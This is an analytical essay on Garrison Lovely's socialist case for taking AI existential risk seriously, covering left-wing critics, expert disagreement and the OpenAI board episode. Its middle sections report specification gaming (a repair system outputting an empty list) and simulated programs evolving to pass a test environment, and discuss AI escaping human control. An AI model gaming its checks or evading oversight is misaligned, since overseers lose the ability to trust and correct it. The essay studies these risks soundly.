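# Garrison Lovely's socialist case for taking AI existential risk seriously

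## The essay and the left-wing scepticism it answered

*Can Humanity Survive AI?* is a long essay by the journalist Garrison Lovely on whether artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity and why socialists in particular should care. The American socialist magazine Jacobin published it in January 2024 as the cover story of a winter issue on AI. Lovely thinks the danger is real enough to act on and that the corporate race for profit makes it worse. Many writers on the left thought, and still think, that the danger is a fantasy or a sales pitch.

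Lovely is a freelance journalist in Brooklyn who hosts a podcast, *The Most Interesting People I Know*. Before the Jacobin piece he was best known for "Confessions of a McKinsey Whistleblower", a cover story in The Nation. He has since written a book on AI, *Obsolete* (2026). The Jacobin essay took him five months. He interviewed or corresponded with three dozen people for it, according to his newsletter post *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, and they disagree sharply. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, fears extinction. The complexity researcher Melanie Mitchell told Lovely there was no evidence for that fear. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), seemed fairly relaxed about machines replacing "meat humans".

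Lovely also discloses ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good and that supplied early money and people for work on AI risk. After coming across EA in 2017, he gave 10 to 20 percent of his income to charities for global health and against factory farming, helped organise a local group, and worked at a related anti-poverty nonprofit. EA Funds, a grant-maker within the movement, once gave him a grant for his work at New York Focus, a news site on New York politics. EA Funds gets money from Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz, which was the leading funder of AI safety organisations, many of which appear in the essay. His financial tie is therefore small and indirect, though his personal tie to the movement is considerable. Lovely adds that he regarded the movement's AI people "with some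 wariness", because the problem they worked on was so uncertain and so much avoidable suffering was already happening.

### Three camps

An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. The usual case for counting AI among such risks starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system at least as good as humans at almost any intellectual task. Once AI systems can improve AI, their abilities might grow very fast, which people in the field call an intelligence explosion. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or society want. If nobody has solved it before such an explosion, humans could be unable to stop an AI system whose goals conflict with theirs.

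Lovely sorts the people who argue about AI risk into three camps. One camp, AI safety, consists of researchers and advocates chiefly worried about catastrophe from advanced AI. Its best-known scientists are Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 to speak more freely. That month both signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and several hundred others also signed it.

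The AI ethics camp consists of researchers and advocates concerned mainly with present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and bad working conditions. Lovely interviewed two of its leading figures, Joy Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji. Buolamwini's best-known study, written with Timnit Gebru in 2018, tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The worst program misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women, while every program misclassified fewer than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men. People in this camp mostly told Lovely that they expect existing harms to grow, with harsher discrimination in sentencing and lending, more workplaces run like an Amazon warehouse, and a richer technological elite. They worry that institutions will give too much responsibility to biased, unreliable systems.

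AI boosters think AI will bring abundance and that the main danger is slowing it down. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has written that deaths AI could have prevented, had it not been delayed, are "a form of murder". Boosters and the safety camp agree that AGI is possible, which most of the ethics camp doesn't accept. But the ethics and safety camps have a good deal in common on who should hold power over the technology.

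Lovely complains that when socialists wrote about AI, they wrote about discrimination or about automation in a world of weak unions, and were "conspicuously quiet" about the possibility that AI could kill everyone. This needs a small qualification. As his own essay notes, Jacobin reported in May 2023 that policy researchers worried about existential risk had probably helped bring about American limits on selling advanced chips to China. The left had therefore discussed these researchers' influence, but had said much less about whether they were right.

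### "Hypothetical computer monster"

Lovely had made a version of the argument sixteen months earlier, also in Jacobin. *The Socialist Case for Longtermism* (2022) defended longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in decisions now. Humans might have around 700,000 years left if they last as long as a typical mammalian species, in which case nearly everyone who will ever live has not yet been born. Lovely borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which someone breaks a bottle in the woods and the glass cuts a girl a century later. It would be odd to call that person blameless because the girl had not been born when the bottle broke. Socialists already reason this way about climate change, and Lovely thought they should apply the same reasoning to other dangers, including AI.

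When Lovely shared the article on Twitter, Nathan J. Robinson, the founder and editor of the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, replied that AI risk sounds like science fiction. He took to calling the threat a "hypothetical computer monster". Robinson agreed that socialists should care about the future, and in *Defective Altruism* (2022), a long attack on EA that he published the same month, he asked who they are building a better world for if not the people to come. But he could not take the ranking of priorities seriously, and he mocked the idea of leaving evidence-backed poverty relief to work on "stopping Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

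The philosophy student who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog replied in *Nathan Robinson's Primary Argument Against AI Risk*. The student argues that a forecast's strangeness is poor evidence against it, since five degrees of warming and nuclear war also sound like science fiction, and a chatbot would have a generation ago. That seems right. But Robinson had a better point, which the post reports, that superintelligence might be dangerous if it existed, and nobody has shown that it will. Bentham's Bulldog answered that recent progress in AI had outrun nearly everyone's predictions. The post also cites the views of most AI experts and a long report built on "biological anchors", a method that forecasts AGI by comparing the computing power of machines with that of brains. But Bentham's Bulldog is careless with one number, first quoting a survey in which AI researchers gave a 5 percent chance to an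 extremely bad outcome such as extinction, then saying that the mean expert prediction of extinction is 10 percent.

Robinson has since interviewed Lovely about the subject for Current Affairs, and the magazine has published *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, which leaves the extinction question open but treats other catastrophic harms from AI as a clear risk.

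### What the sceptics claim

Left-wing sceptics of AI existential risk make at least five separate claims, and a person can accept some and reject others. Some are stronger than the objection that "it sounds like science fiction". Sceptics raised these claims again in September 2026, after a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. Coxon wrote that almost everyone at Anthropic and OpenAI saw a decent chance of AI killing everybody by the end of the decade.

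#### Words without meaning

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. In a 2021 paper, the linguist Emily Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell called such models "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). They wrote that a model stitches language together from patterns in its training data "without any reference to meaning". They were concerned about environmental damage and the amplification of social bias. Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until late 2020, when Google forced her out after a dispute over a draft of the paper.

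Bender and Alexander Koller had set out the underlying argument a year earlier. They argue that meaning connects words to something outside language, and a training text contains only the words. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns the patterns of their messages so well that it can impersonate one person to the other. Then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never dealt with a bear or a stick, so it has no useful answer. Bender holds that training on form alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning".

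If this is correct, a larger model is only a more fluent parrot, and there is no reason to expect that scaling will lead to AGI. On this view, the harm comes from people who trust models with diagnoses or prison sentences. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, a hostile survey of left-wing writing on the subject, traces versions of the idea through The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1. Its main objection is that the claim is made "in principle", so nothing a model achieves could count against it. A related difficulty is that x-risk depends on what systems can do, and a system that lacks meaning in Bender's sense might still write working code.

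Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made the argument political in *The AI Con* (2025), where they call AI "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets". They say it will not replace most people's jobs but will make those jobs worse. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow made a similar argument in a speech he published in December 2025. He calls a person whom a machine assists a "centaur", and a person who serves as the machine's assistant a "reverse centaur", such as a delivery driver whom cameras and software watch and hurry along all day. He fears that employers will fire capable workers, replace them with AI that cannot do the work, and keep a few people to catch its mistakes and take the blame. On this account, it matters little to workers whether the AI is any good, because their boss only has to believe it is to replace them.

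#### Doom as advertising

Someone has to convince the boss of this, and Doctorow thinks technology executives also need investors to believe in the next round of growth. The sceptics think talk of extinction helps, because saying that a product might end the world implies that it is astonishingly powerful. The technology journalist Brian Merchant, in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (2026), calls this "doom marketing" and lists its audience as investors, partners, consumers and the state. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, wrote of a billionaire campaign to profit from panic. The science writer Philip Ball argued in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry had imposed the story on everyone else.

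The charge does not come only from the left. Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta when Lovely was writing, and Andrew Ng, a founder of Google's AI laboratory, said much the same. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI's future at Cambridge, described the common sense behind the charge to Transformer with some sympathy. A newcomer who sees executives announce that their technology might destroy the world and then build it will conclude that they are either psychopaths or don't believe what they say.

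#### Attention and money

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Lovely that x-risk narratives are "a play to take all the air out of the room", meant to prevent meaningful action in the present. Raji argued more cautiously that if the technology giants know they must be the villain somehow, they would rather the villainy be abstract and far off. This assumes only that the companies have a preference, not that they are carrying out a plot. Lovely found it far more plausible than the idea that large companies want people to think their products might kill everyone.

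Raji also complained that one side "has just way more money and power than the other side". Lovely reports an estimate that AI safety start-ups and nonprofits received $144 million in 2022, four times the amount in 2020, but he could not find an equivalent total for AI ethics. The estimate gives Raji's complaint some support, though it can't show that the money would otherwise have gone to ethics. Both camps also have far less money than the industry, which received more than $600 billion in corporate investment between 2020 and 2022.

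In 2026 critics could point to a longer list of neglected harms. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons, while executives get "incredibly rich". Branko Marcetic argued in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that overstating what AI can do has encouraged its use in war and health care before it is ready, and makes people who don't know the technology more likely to accept its errors. If Marcetic is right, exaggeration causes harm as well as taking up attention.

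#### Rules that suit the companies

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape rules to their own advantage, even though those rules are meant to restrain them. With AI, expensive licences and tests could burden small rivals more than OpenAI or Google, and rules that target some terrible future system could leave today's products alone. Myers West saw the second problem in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to share safety test results only for models probably larger than any trained by then. She called such size thresholds a "massive carveout".

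Altman's conduct in 2023 reinforced this suspicion. In May he urged the US Senate to regulate AI. But in Europe, where lawmakers were drafting rules that would bind his existing products, he lobbied against strict ones and briefly threatened to withdraw from the region.

People can distrust AI companies and still take the danger seriously. When the heads of the leading AI companies called for a "pause" in September 2026, the digital rights group Fight for the Future published a statement titled *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). Its director, Evan Greer, said that nobody could trust these billionaires to regulate themselves, but that the technology was dangerous. She wanted strict regulation of both existing and future harms.

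#### A rich man's creed

Finally, the sceptics trace the idea of x-risk to a cluster of futurist movements (transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism). Gebru and the historian of ideas Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for these movements, which, in their view, drive the race to AGI. Torres made the case against the last two in Current Affairs' *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023). The philosopher Alice Crary, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, describes a programme of averting extinction so that humans or their digital descendants can colonise other planets for perhaps trillions of years. On that scale, present poverty can seem negligible. Robinson thought a humanity that lived by this programme would be "a kind of cancer on the universe". He also complained that effective altruists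 keep asking how the rich should spend their money, when a government could tax it.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that talk of doom is advertising. According to a passage on TESCREAL reproduced in Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025), "Building AGI was initially about utopia rather than profit", with profit becoming important later. If so, at least some executives mean what they say about AGI's power. Both claims can be true, either of different people or of one person at different times. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, blames both worldview and opportunism for the field's long habit of bold prediction. But a critic who makes both claims should specify which applies to whom.

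In *Why We Fear AI* (2025), Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer read nightmares about AI as nightmares about capitalism, in which employers already use machines to cheapen and discipline labour. They think people are afraid of something real but misidentify it. This is probably the sceptical position closest to Lovely's, since he also compares AI systems that pursue the wrong goal to companies that pursue profit. But he thinks the machines could be dangerous as well.

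### Merchant's half-concession

Merchant published his essay on 12 September 2026, a few days after Coxon's resignation, because people who rarely talked about AI kept asking him whether it was going to kill them. He told them no, but he would not say the same of the AI companies. He said they were building tools for surveillance and automation, had let their systems carry out "felony hacks of other companies", and had supplied a government with software-generated kill lists. He argued that AI systems had done these things "because people have programmed, calibrated, and directed them to", not because they had all-powerful minds of their own.

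Merchant flatly denies the extinction claim, but he noticed that the warning had spread much further than similar ones in 2023. He attributed this largely to changed circumstances rather than the quality of the argument. The companies had become vastly richer. People had seen how the companies' executives behaved, had data centres going up near their homes, and had read a year of headlines about AI models going rogue. Merchant concluded that the idea of killer AI, which he considers false, "may help fuel the movement" against big technology companies.

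He was puzzled about why the people who run these companies are still building their products if they believe there is even an outside chance that those products will kill everyone. He put the question to the writers Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor the next day in *AI may “kill all humans,” industry leaders say* (2026).

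## Lovely's argument, step by step

Merchant wanted to know why people would build something they think might kill everyone. Lovely's answer, two years earlier, was that they are competing, and a company that holds back loses money and influence to one that doesn't. Lovely never sets out his case as premises, but it goes roughly like this:

1. AI companies compete to build AGI and pass the risks on to everyone else.
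2. Employers want AGI because it would be a worker without wages, rest or unions.
3. Such workers could multiply quickly and do the research that improves AI.
4. A very capable system could be dangerous without any malice if people stood in the way of its goal, and its owners would be reluctant to switch it off.
5. Companies and AI systems both optimize for a target and sacrifice whatever the target leaves out.
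6. Even a small probability of extinction is enough to justify action.
7. If socialists stay out of the debate, other people will decide what AI is for.

Lovely concludes that the conflict over AI is "capitalism versus humanity". The premises don't all depend on one another, so someone who rejects every claim about extinction could still accept those about competition, labour and who makes decisions about AI.

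### Bard and the OpenAI board

Lovely's first piece of evidence for the race is Google's chatbot, Bard. Under pressure from OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, Google declared a "code red", loosened its limits on risk and rushed Bard out over the objections of staff, who had called it "a pathological liar" and "cringe-worthy" in internal discussions. This is good evidence of haste, but weaker evidence that companies will risk extinction, since the harm from a chatbot that makes things up is mostly ordinary.

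His main example is OpenAI. A nonprofit board controlled the company and had a legal duty to "humanity" rather than to investors. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board fired Sam Altman, vaguely citing a lack of candour. By early Monday Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, was offering jobs to Altman and every employee, and the vast majority of the staff threatened to accept unless Altman came back. The staff had money at stake because the firing had disrupted a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Early on Wednesday OpenAI announced Altman's return, and most of the directors behind the firing lost their seats. Lovely agrees with The Atlantic that "the money always wins".

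But Lovely himself reports that the directors acted out of a general mistrust of Altman, not an immediate worry about safety, so the episode doesn't quite show money defeating a safety decision. The closest thing to a safety dispute was over a paper by one director, Helen Toner. Altman thought it criticised OpenAI's commitment to safety, and he reportedly used dishonest tactics to try to remove her. The episode does show that a board with formal power over a company couldn't maintain a decision for a week once investors and staff both stood to lose by it. A board that acted purely on safety grounds would presumably have faced the same pressure.

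One developer at a leading lab gave Lovely an account of how idealists get into this position. The developer said the labs' leaders mostly believe that AI will make money unnecessary, so they pursue profit only to raise funds, but then investors start pushing for profit. The sums have since grown. Global corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports in *Our latest work* that Anthropic, founded by safety-minded former OpenAI staff, spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

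### Workers who multiply

Lovely explains what the investors are hoping for by citing Marx, who wrote that a machine is "a means for producing surplus-value". Surplus value is the value workers produce beyond their pay. Lovely also cites Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who timed workers' movements to prescribe the fastest way of doing each task. He groups Taylor with Jeff Bezos as managers who resent how people fall short of machines. Under industrial capitalism, employers have long tried to make workers more like machines, and AGI would let them do without workers. It would need no bathroom breaks and could not unionise, and its only wage would be the cost of computation, as Lovely put it in his newsletter, Obsolete. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, told him that humans are "just very inefficient creatures for making money".

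Marx's theory of value is awkward for this step of the argument. He held that only human labour creates new value, so on his theory an economy with no workers would produce no surplus value. But this doesn't weaken Lovely's argument much, because each company still gains by automating before its rivals do, whatever happens to them all in the end.

Lovely then asks what happens if a future model, "GPT-7", can do most of a human worker's tasks and costs a few dollars per day's work. Each copy would earn more than it costs, so its owner would run more copies, and there could eventually be billions.

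The speed of the feedback loop depends heavily on the cost of hardware and the price of the work, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a copy costs $5 a day to run and earns its owner $50, for a profit of $45. If the owner could rent unlimited computing power at that price and spent all the profit on more copies, each copy would pay for nine more the next day, and a thousand copies would become a billion in six days. This can't happen, because copies run on chips that have to be manufactured. Suppose instead that each new copy requires $10,000 of hardware. The number then doubles about every five months, and it takes more than eight years to get from a thousand to a billion. The price of the work should also fall as the number of copies grows. If each one earned only $10 a day, doubling would take nearly four years. Outside investment could speed all of this up, but the supply of chips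 and the demand for the work would still limit growth.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimates the real scale. OpenAI's GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. A person thinks the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would make GPT-5 equal to 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person one hour, which would make it equal to between 2.4 and 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated about 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do.

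The same calculation puts the cost of that hour's work at $1 to $10, against $50 to $100 for a software engineer. A full day would cost $8 to $80, somewhat more than Lovely's few dollars but still cheap. Yet Landymore (2026), in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*, quotes a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia whose team spends far more on computing than on its employees. This doesn't mean that AI costs more for the same work, since engineers now run many agents at once and some boast about their large bills. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, according to one of the 2026 reports listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Another estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the best models, or billions on efficient open ones.

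So the billions no longer look outlandish. It is more doubtful that each copy can do most of a person's job. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two strongest, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own real work. None met the standard it would expect of an employee.

Lovely also suggests that the copies could improve AI itself, which would set off an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this idea rests on assumptions about growth that its defenders haven't adequately supported. The economist Phil Trammell (2026) raises a more specific difficulty in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Two identical factories make twice as many goods, but two identical research teams may just make the same discovery twice, and the second copy of a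 blueprint is worth almost nothing. Millions of AI researchers might therefore duplicate each other's work. Both objections count against a sudden explosion more than against AI becoming powerful at all. Lovely's fallback is that no single system has to be superintelligent if there are enough copies of a human-level one.

### Ants and empty lists

Lovely argues, as is standard in AI safety, that an AI system could kill people because they were an obstacle to its goal, even if it had nothing against them. He borrows an illustration from Stephen Hawking, in which someone building a hydroelectric dam doesn't hate ants but floods an anthill that is in the area.

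As evidence that simple goals can produce behaviour nobody wanted, Lovely mentions a program that was supposed to fix sorting errors in a list but deleted the list, and an AI model that was "playing dead" to avoid being identified on safety tests. The second example, and apparently the first, comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes about simulated evolution by Lehman, Clune and colleagues. In the paper's similar sorting story, a system that repaired software by mutation and selection got a perfect score by making the program always return an empty list, because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

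The "playing dead" story is quite different from Lovely's version. It involved no AI model in the modern sense and no safety test. Charles Ofria was studying small self-replicating programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. His system measured each mutant's replication speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed flat for a while and then started rising, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Ofria randomised the inputs. The programs then evolved to do the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, so some would pass the test by luck. He solved the problem by tracking replication speeds along each line of descent.

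Ofria was deleting the programs that looked fast, so the survivors were fast programs that didn't look it. None of them was trying to deceive him. The experiment is still a reason to worry about developers who train a system until it passes a test, but it isn't the example Lovely needed, of a system that pursues a goal and treats people as obstacles. Lovely acknowledges that the evidence on this was thin in 2023. Melanie Mitchell, Sarah Myers West and Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, all told him they had seen no convincing evidence that AI systems were becoming more autonomous, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seemed to agree that the systems of the time were not worryingly autonomous. Lovely replied that companies were working hard to make them more autonomous because that would be more profitable.

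Lovely is more original on the common objection that people could just unplug a dangerous system. Writers on AI safety usually answer that a clever enough system would prevent this, but Lovely says its owners would. By the time an AI system could threaten humanity, it would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and it might be easier to unplug the New York Stock Exchange. This argument depends on owners protecting their property, so it requires no speculation about machine cunning. The example is imperfect, since the exchange did close for more than four months in 1914, when war broke out in Europe. People can switch off very valuable things when the danger is plain and the owners are frightened too, but with AI the danger would probably be in dispute until late. The Altman affair is better evidence here than it was for the claim about safety and money, because the board only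 tried to replace one executive and failed within five days.

### Is a company like a misaligned AI?

Lovely next compares AI systems to companies, the comparison most likely to appeal to socialists. A company that maximizes profit will poison a river if doing so is free, and an AI system that maximizes a reward will neglect anything the reward doesn't measure. In both cases, Lovely argues, the results get more extreme as the optimizer becomes more capable and more ruthless. He wrote in Obsolete that he isn't reassured when his left-wing friends say capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence.

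Pollution and misalignment share a mechanism. Lehman and colleagues compare their misbehaving programs to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people are under pressure to maximize it. So comparing the two helps explain misalignment, particularly to a reader who has thought about pollution but never about reward functions.

The comparison between companies and superintelligence is much weaker as an argument that AI could cause extinction. Companies consist of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or go to prison, and companies need living workers and customers. A sceptic could even use the comparison against Lovely, since humanity has lived with these supposed superintelligences for centuries. Lovely can answer that AGI would remove those restraints, because a company with no human staff has nobody who can refuse orders. But the argument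 then depends more on how AGI differs from a company than on how it resembles one.

The causal argument, that companies choose what AI systems are for, is better than the analogy between the two. Markus Anderljung, of the AI policy think tank GovAI, told Lovely that people who worry about capitalism should worry more about an economy run by AI systems "explicitly trained to maximize profit". If this is right, solving alignment would not be enough by itself, because a perfectly obedient system could still do a great deal of damage for its owner.

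### Five percent

David Chalmers, the philosopher of mind, told Lovely that a 5 percent chance of human-level AI would be reason enough to take it seriously. That figure is the probability that human-level AI will arrive, not that it will cause extinction. If it had a 5 percent chance of arriving and then a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, the risk of extinction would be 0.5 percent. Lovely bases his own estimate of extinction risk on surveys of experts, which he thinks suggest "at least a few-percent chance". In the best-known survey, from 2022, nearly half of the machine-learning researchers who responded gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

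The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore such numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability from past cases or from a reliable theory, and that neither exists for extinction by AI. That leaves guesses, which vary widely. In a months-long tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median among forecasters with strong track records was 0.38 percent. Track records don't help much either. Suppose one forecaster is perfect and another is just as good but never gives any event less than a 1 percent chance. By one common scoring method, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart.

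They also see a version of Pascal's wager here. If extinction is bad enough, almost any probability of it seems to justify almost any policy. Even the sceptical figure of 0.38 percent, multiplied by eight billion people, comes to an expected 30 million deaths, without counting future generations. This makes AI look like an emergency, but the calculation depends entirely on a probability that nobody can check.

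Lovely has a partial reply. A reader commented under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that uncertainty counts against both sides, and this seems correct. Narayanan and Kapoor go on to say that restricting AI development is unnecessary, but nobody can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Much of the disagreement is about who has the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on anyone who wants the state to limit people's freedom. Lovely objects that companies are imposing risks "the rest of us never agreed to bear", which would put the burden on the companies.

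Lovely mostly asks the left not to dismiss AI risk. Rough probabilities are enough to justify that, though they probably can't settle how much a government should spend on it or whether it matters more than malaria. He also makes the case without probabilities, by comparing AI to climate change. Scientists took nearly a century to reach a consensus on climate change, and if AI keeps improving quickly, there may not be decades to wait for one on AI risk.

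### Who decides what AI is for

By 2023 American politicians were alarmed about AI. Lovely argues that if only technologists are willing to tell these politicians that AI systems have improved dramatically and might become dangerous, the politicians will listen mainly to technologists, and socialists will be "ceding their seat at the table". He cites the AI ethics researcher Kristian Lum, who warned that her field would lose credibility if it kept calling language models snake oil.

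He is right that this holds even for readers who find extinction "more fi than sci". Someone would still have to decide what a controllable AGI should do, which he compares to writing a new country's constitution, and at the moment companies are deciding. The lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick argues in *Extinction-level capitalism* that even if AI works exactly as intended, it will concentrate capital further and gradually corrode liberal democracy. Lovely's argument still requires AI to be powerful enough to matter, so this part won't persuade anyone who thinks AGI is a sales pitch. It also requires that politics can change the outcome. As evidence, he cites Myers West, who told him that facial recognition looked inevitable in 2018 and that many places have since banned it.

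The phrase "capitalism versus humanity" is stronger than Lovely's argument supports. One of his section headings, "Capitalism Makes It Worse", fits the argument better. Some of the people in his essay want to build superintelligence for glory or because they hope to live forever, and a government with no shareholders could race for military reasons. Many of the safety groups he counts on humanity's side also depend on a billionaire's money.

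### Slowing down, and China

The essay calls for action but contains little policy. Lovely says there are too many proposals to discuss properly and picks out one message, "slow down", which would give governments and the public time to catch up. He mentions protection for whistleblowers and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which both the ethics and safety camps support. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than anyone to popularise the fear of AGI, told him that all AI hardware should go into a limited number of data centres under international supervision, with a treaty binding every government equally. Lovely calls this a "maximalist position" and neither endorses nor rejects it. Yudkowsky's treaty makes sense only if the risk of extinction is substantial, but protecting whistleblowers would be worthwhile even if that risk were zero.

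The usual objection to any slowdown is that China would pull ahead. Lovely answers with a June 2023 article by Toner and two political scientists. The Chinese researchers they interviewed thought their country's language models were at least two to three years behind America's. Chinese developers also relied heavily on reproducing and adapting foreign research, so an American slowdown would probably slow them too. Lovely adds that China had regulated AI faster than any other major country. Yudkowsky argues that it is not in China's interest "to commit suicide along with the rest of humanity".

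The argument from dependence gets weaker as Chinese companies close the gap and do more original work. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on that gap, but it works only if the Chinese government agrees that the danger is real. Lovely accepts that national rules alone would not be enough, but he hopes that strict ones would show other countries how seriously a government takes the risk. He found some encouragement in November 2023, when 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England, and when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed AI safety.

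None of this is specifically socialist, and a liberal who wanted stricter regulation could agree with all of it. Lovely doesn't call for public ownership of AI companies or data centres, or for giving workers a say in how employers use the technology. He has no plan for sharing out what AGI would produce, though he said on the radio programme This Is Hell! that if AGI replaced most human labour, what happened to the surplus would be a political matter. He also pointed out that no mechanism would make OpenAI keep its promise to put all returns above a hundred times an investment into its nonprofit. Other writers have said more about AI under socialism and about redistribution. Paul Demarty, in *Artificial intelligence, human flourishing*, an essay in the British communist paper Weekly Worker, asks what role AI should play in a socialist society, if any. In June 2026 Trammell and Anson Ho sorted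 the main proposals for universal redistribution after AGI, in a newsletter listed on Epoch AI's economics page.

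## How the essay was received and what Lovely argued next

The essay's first critics also doubted that the problem was specifically capitalist. Lovely announced the piece on online forums for AI safety and effective altruism (EA), where most of the commenters liked it. One called it "by far the strongest argument" for leftists they had seen, but hoped its many references to EA wouldn't put leftists off. Another had sent it to very sceptical friends, who took it unusually well. But most people on these forums already worried about AI, so their praise is weak evidence that the essay persuades socialists.

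One commenter objected that socialists would build dangerous AI too. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, but it built nuclear and biological weapons, and Chernobyl and the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk suggest it was no more careful than capitalist countries. In China, the state sets much of the direction of AI development for reasons of security and growth. A second commenter thought capitalism did make a difference, because AI needs enormous amounts of computing hardware and under capitalism whoever owns the hardware gets the income from it. A central planner could in theory spend a fifth of GDP on computers, but the officials responsible would gain little more than anybody else. The first commenter accepted that capitalism probably speeds AI up, but not by enough to make capitalism the main way of thinking about extinction.

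Lovely answered that he had tried to describe the world as it is, without claiming much about other economic systems. He still thought companies had the stronger motive, because replacing workers cuts one of a company's largest costs, while a government has to weigh growth and military advantage against stability and its own popularity. He expanded on this in June 2024 in *What do socialism and effective altruism have in common?*, an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast with its host, Spencer Greenberg. People on American welfare are mostly expected to look for work, Lovely said, so the system could not handle 90 percent unemployment even if the country were richer than ever.

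This explains why a government might hesitate in peacetime, but the Soviet example is about military rivalry, where governments have often not hesitated. Lovely seems to have since accepted much of the commenter's point. In a late 2024 Current Affairs interview, *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, he told Nathan Robinson that capitalist competition had driven many of the recent dangerous practices, but that the deeper cause was competition in general, which gets "even scarier" between countries.

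Another commenter criticized Lovely's comparison between companies and AI systems. Lovely had written of superhuman agents that "ruthlessly optimize" for a reward. The commenter said that existing language models accept correction more or less by default, and that people have little reason to build a ruthless agent that would predictably harm them. If superhuman agents are ruthless by definition, the claim is true but uninformative about the systems people will build. Someone could build a ruthless one by accident, but Lovely would have to make that case.

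### Questions from Greenberg and Robinson

Greenberg asked whether a profit-making company could account for the risk of extinction. Lovely answered that bankruptcy and extinction are much the same for a company that maximizes shareholder value, because it can't lose more than everything it has, while its possible profits have no limit. Suppose a company worth $100 billion can release a system that has a 90 percent chance of tripling its value and a 10 percent chance of ruining it. The gamble is worth $270 billion on average, so the company should take it, and the calculation is the same whether "ruin" means the company fails or everyone dies.

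Lovely called this a "fun little idea", and it probably proves less than it seems to. As he said, directors and shareholders can tell bankruptcy from extinction. An investor who owns a small part of every company would lose one holding if a company went bankrupt, but everything if humanity went extinct. Lovely needs his other point, about who starts AI companies, to explain why such people would gamble anyway. Founders tend to be unusually ambitious and optimistic, and each trusts their own team more than the competition. They can push one another to cut corners even if they all mean well.

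Lovely gave Robinson a better example of safety conflicting with commercial interests than the fight over Sam Altman's job, where the directors who fired Altman had mixed motives. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out, within four years, how to align a superintelligent system. The company promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had at the time, which put safety research in competition with commercial products for the same chips. A year later OpenAI had disbanded the team and both of its leaders had left, one of them complaining that the company had put products ahead of safety. Lovely cited a report that the team never received the promised computing power.

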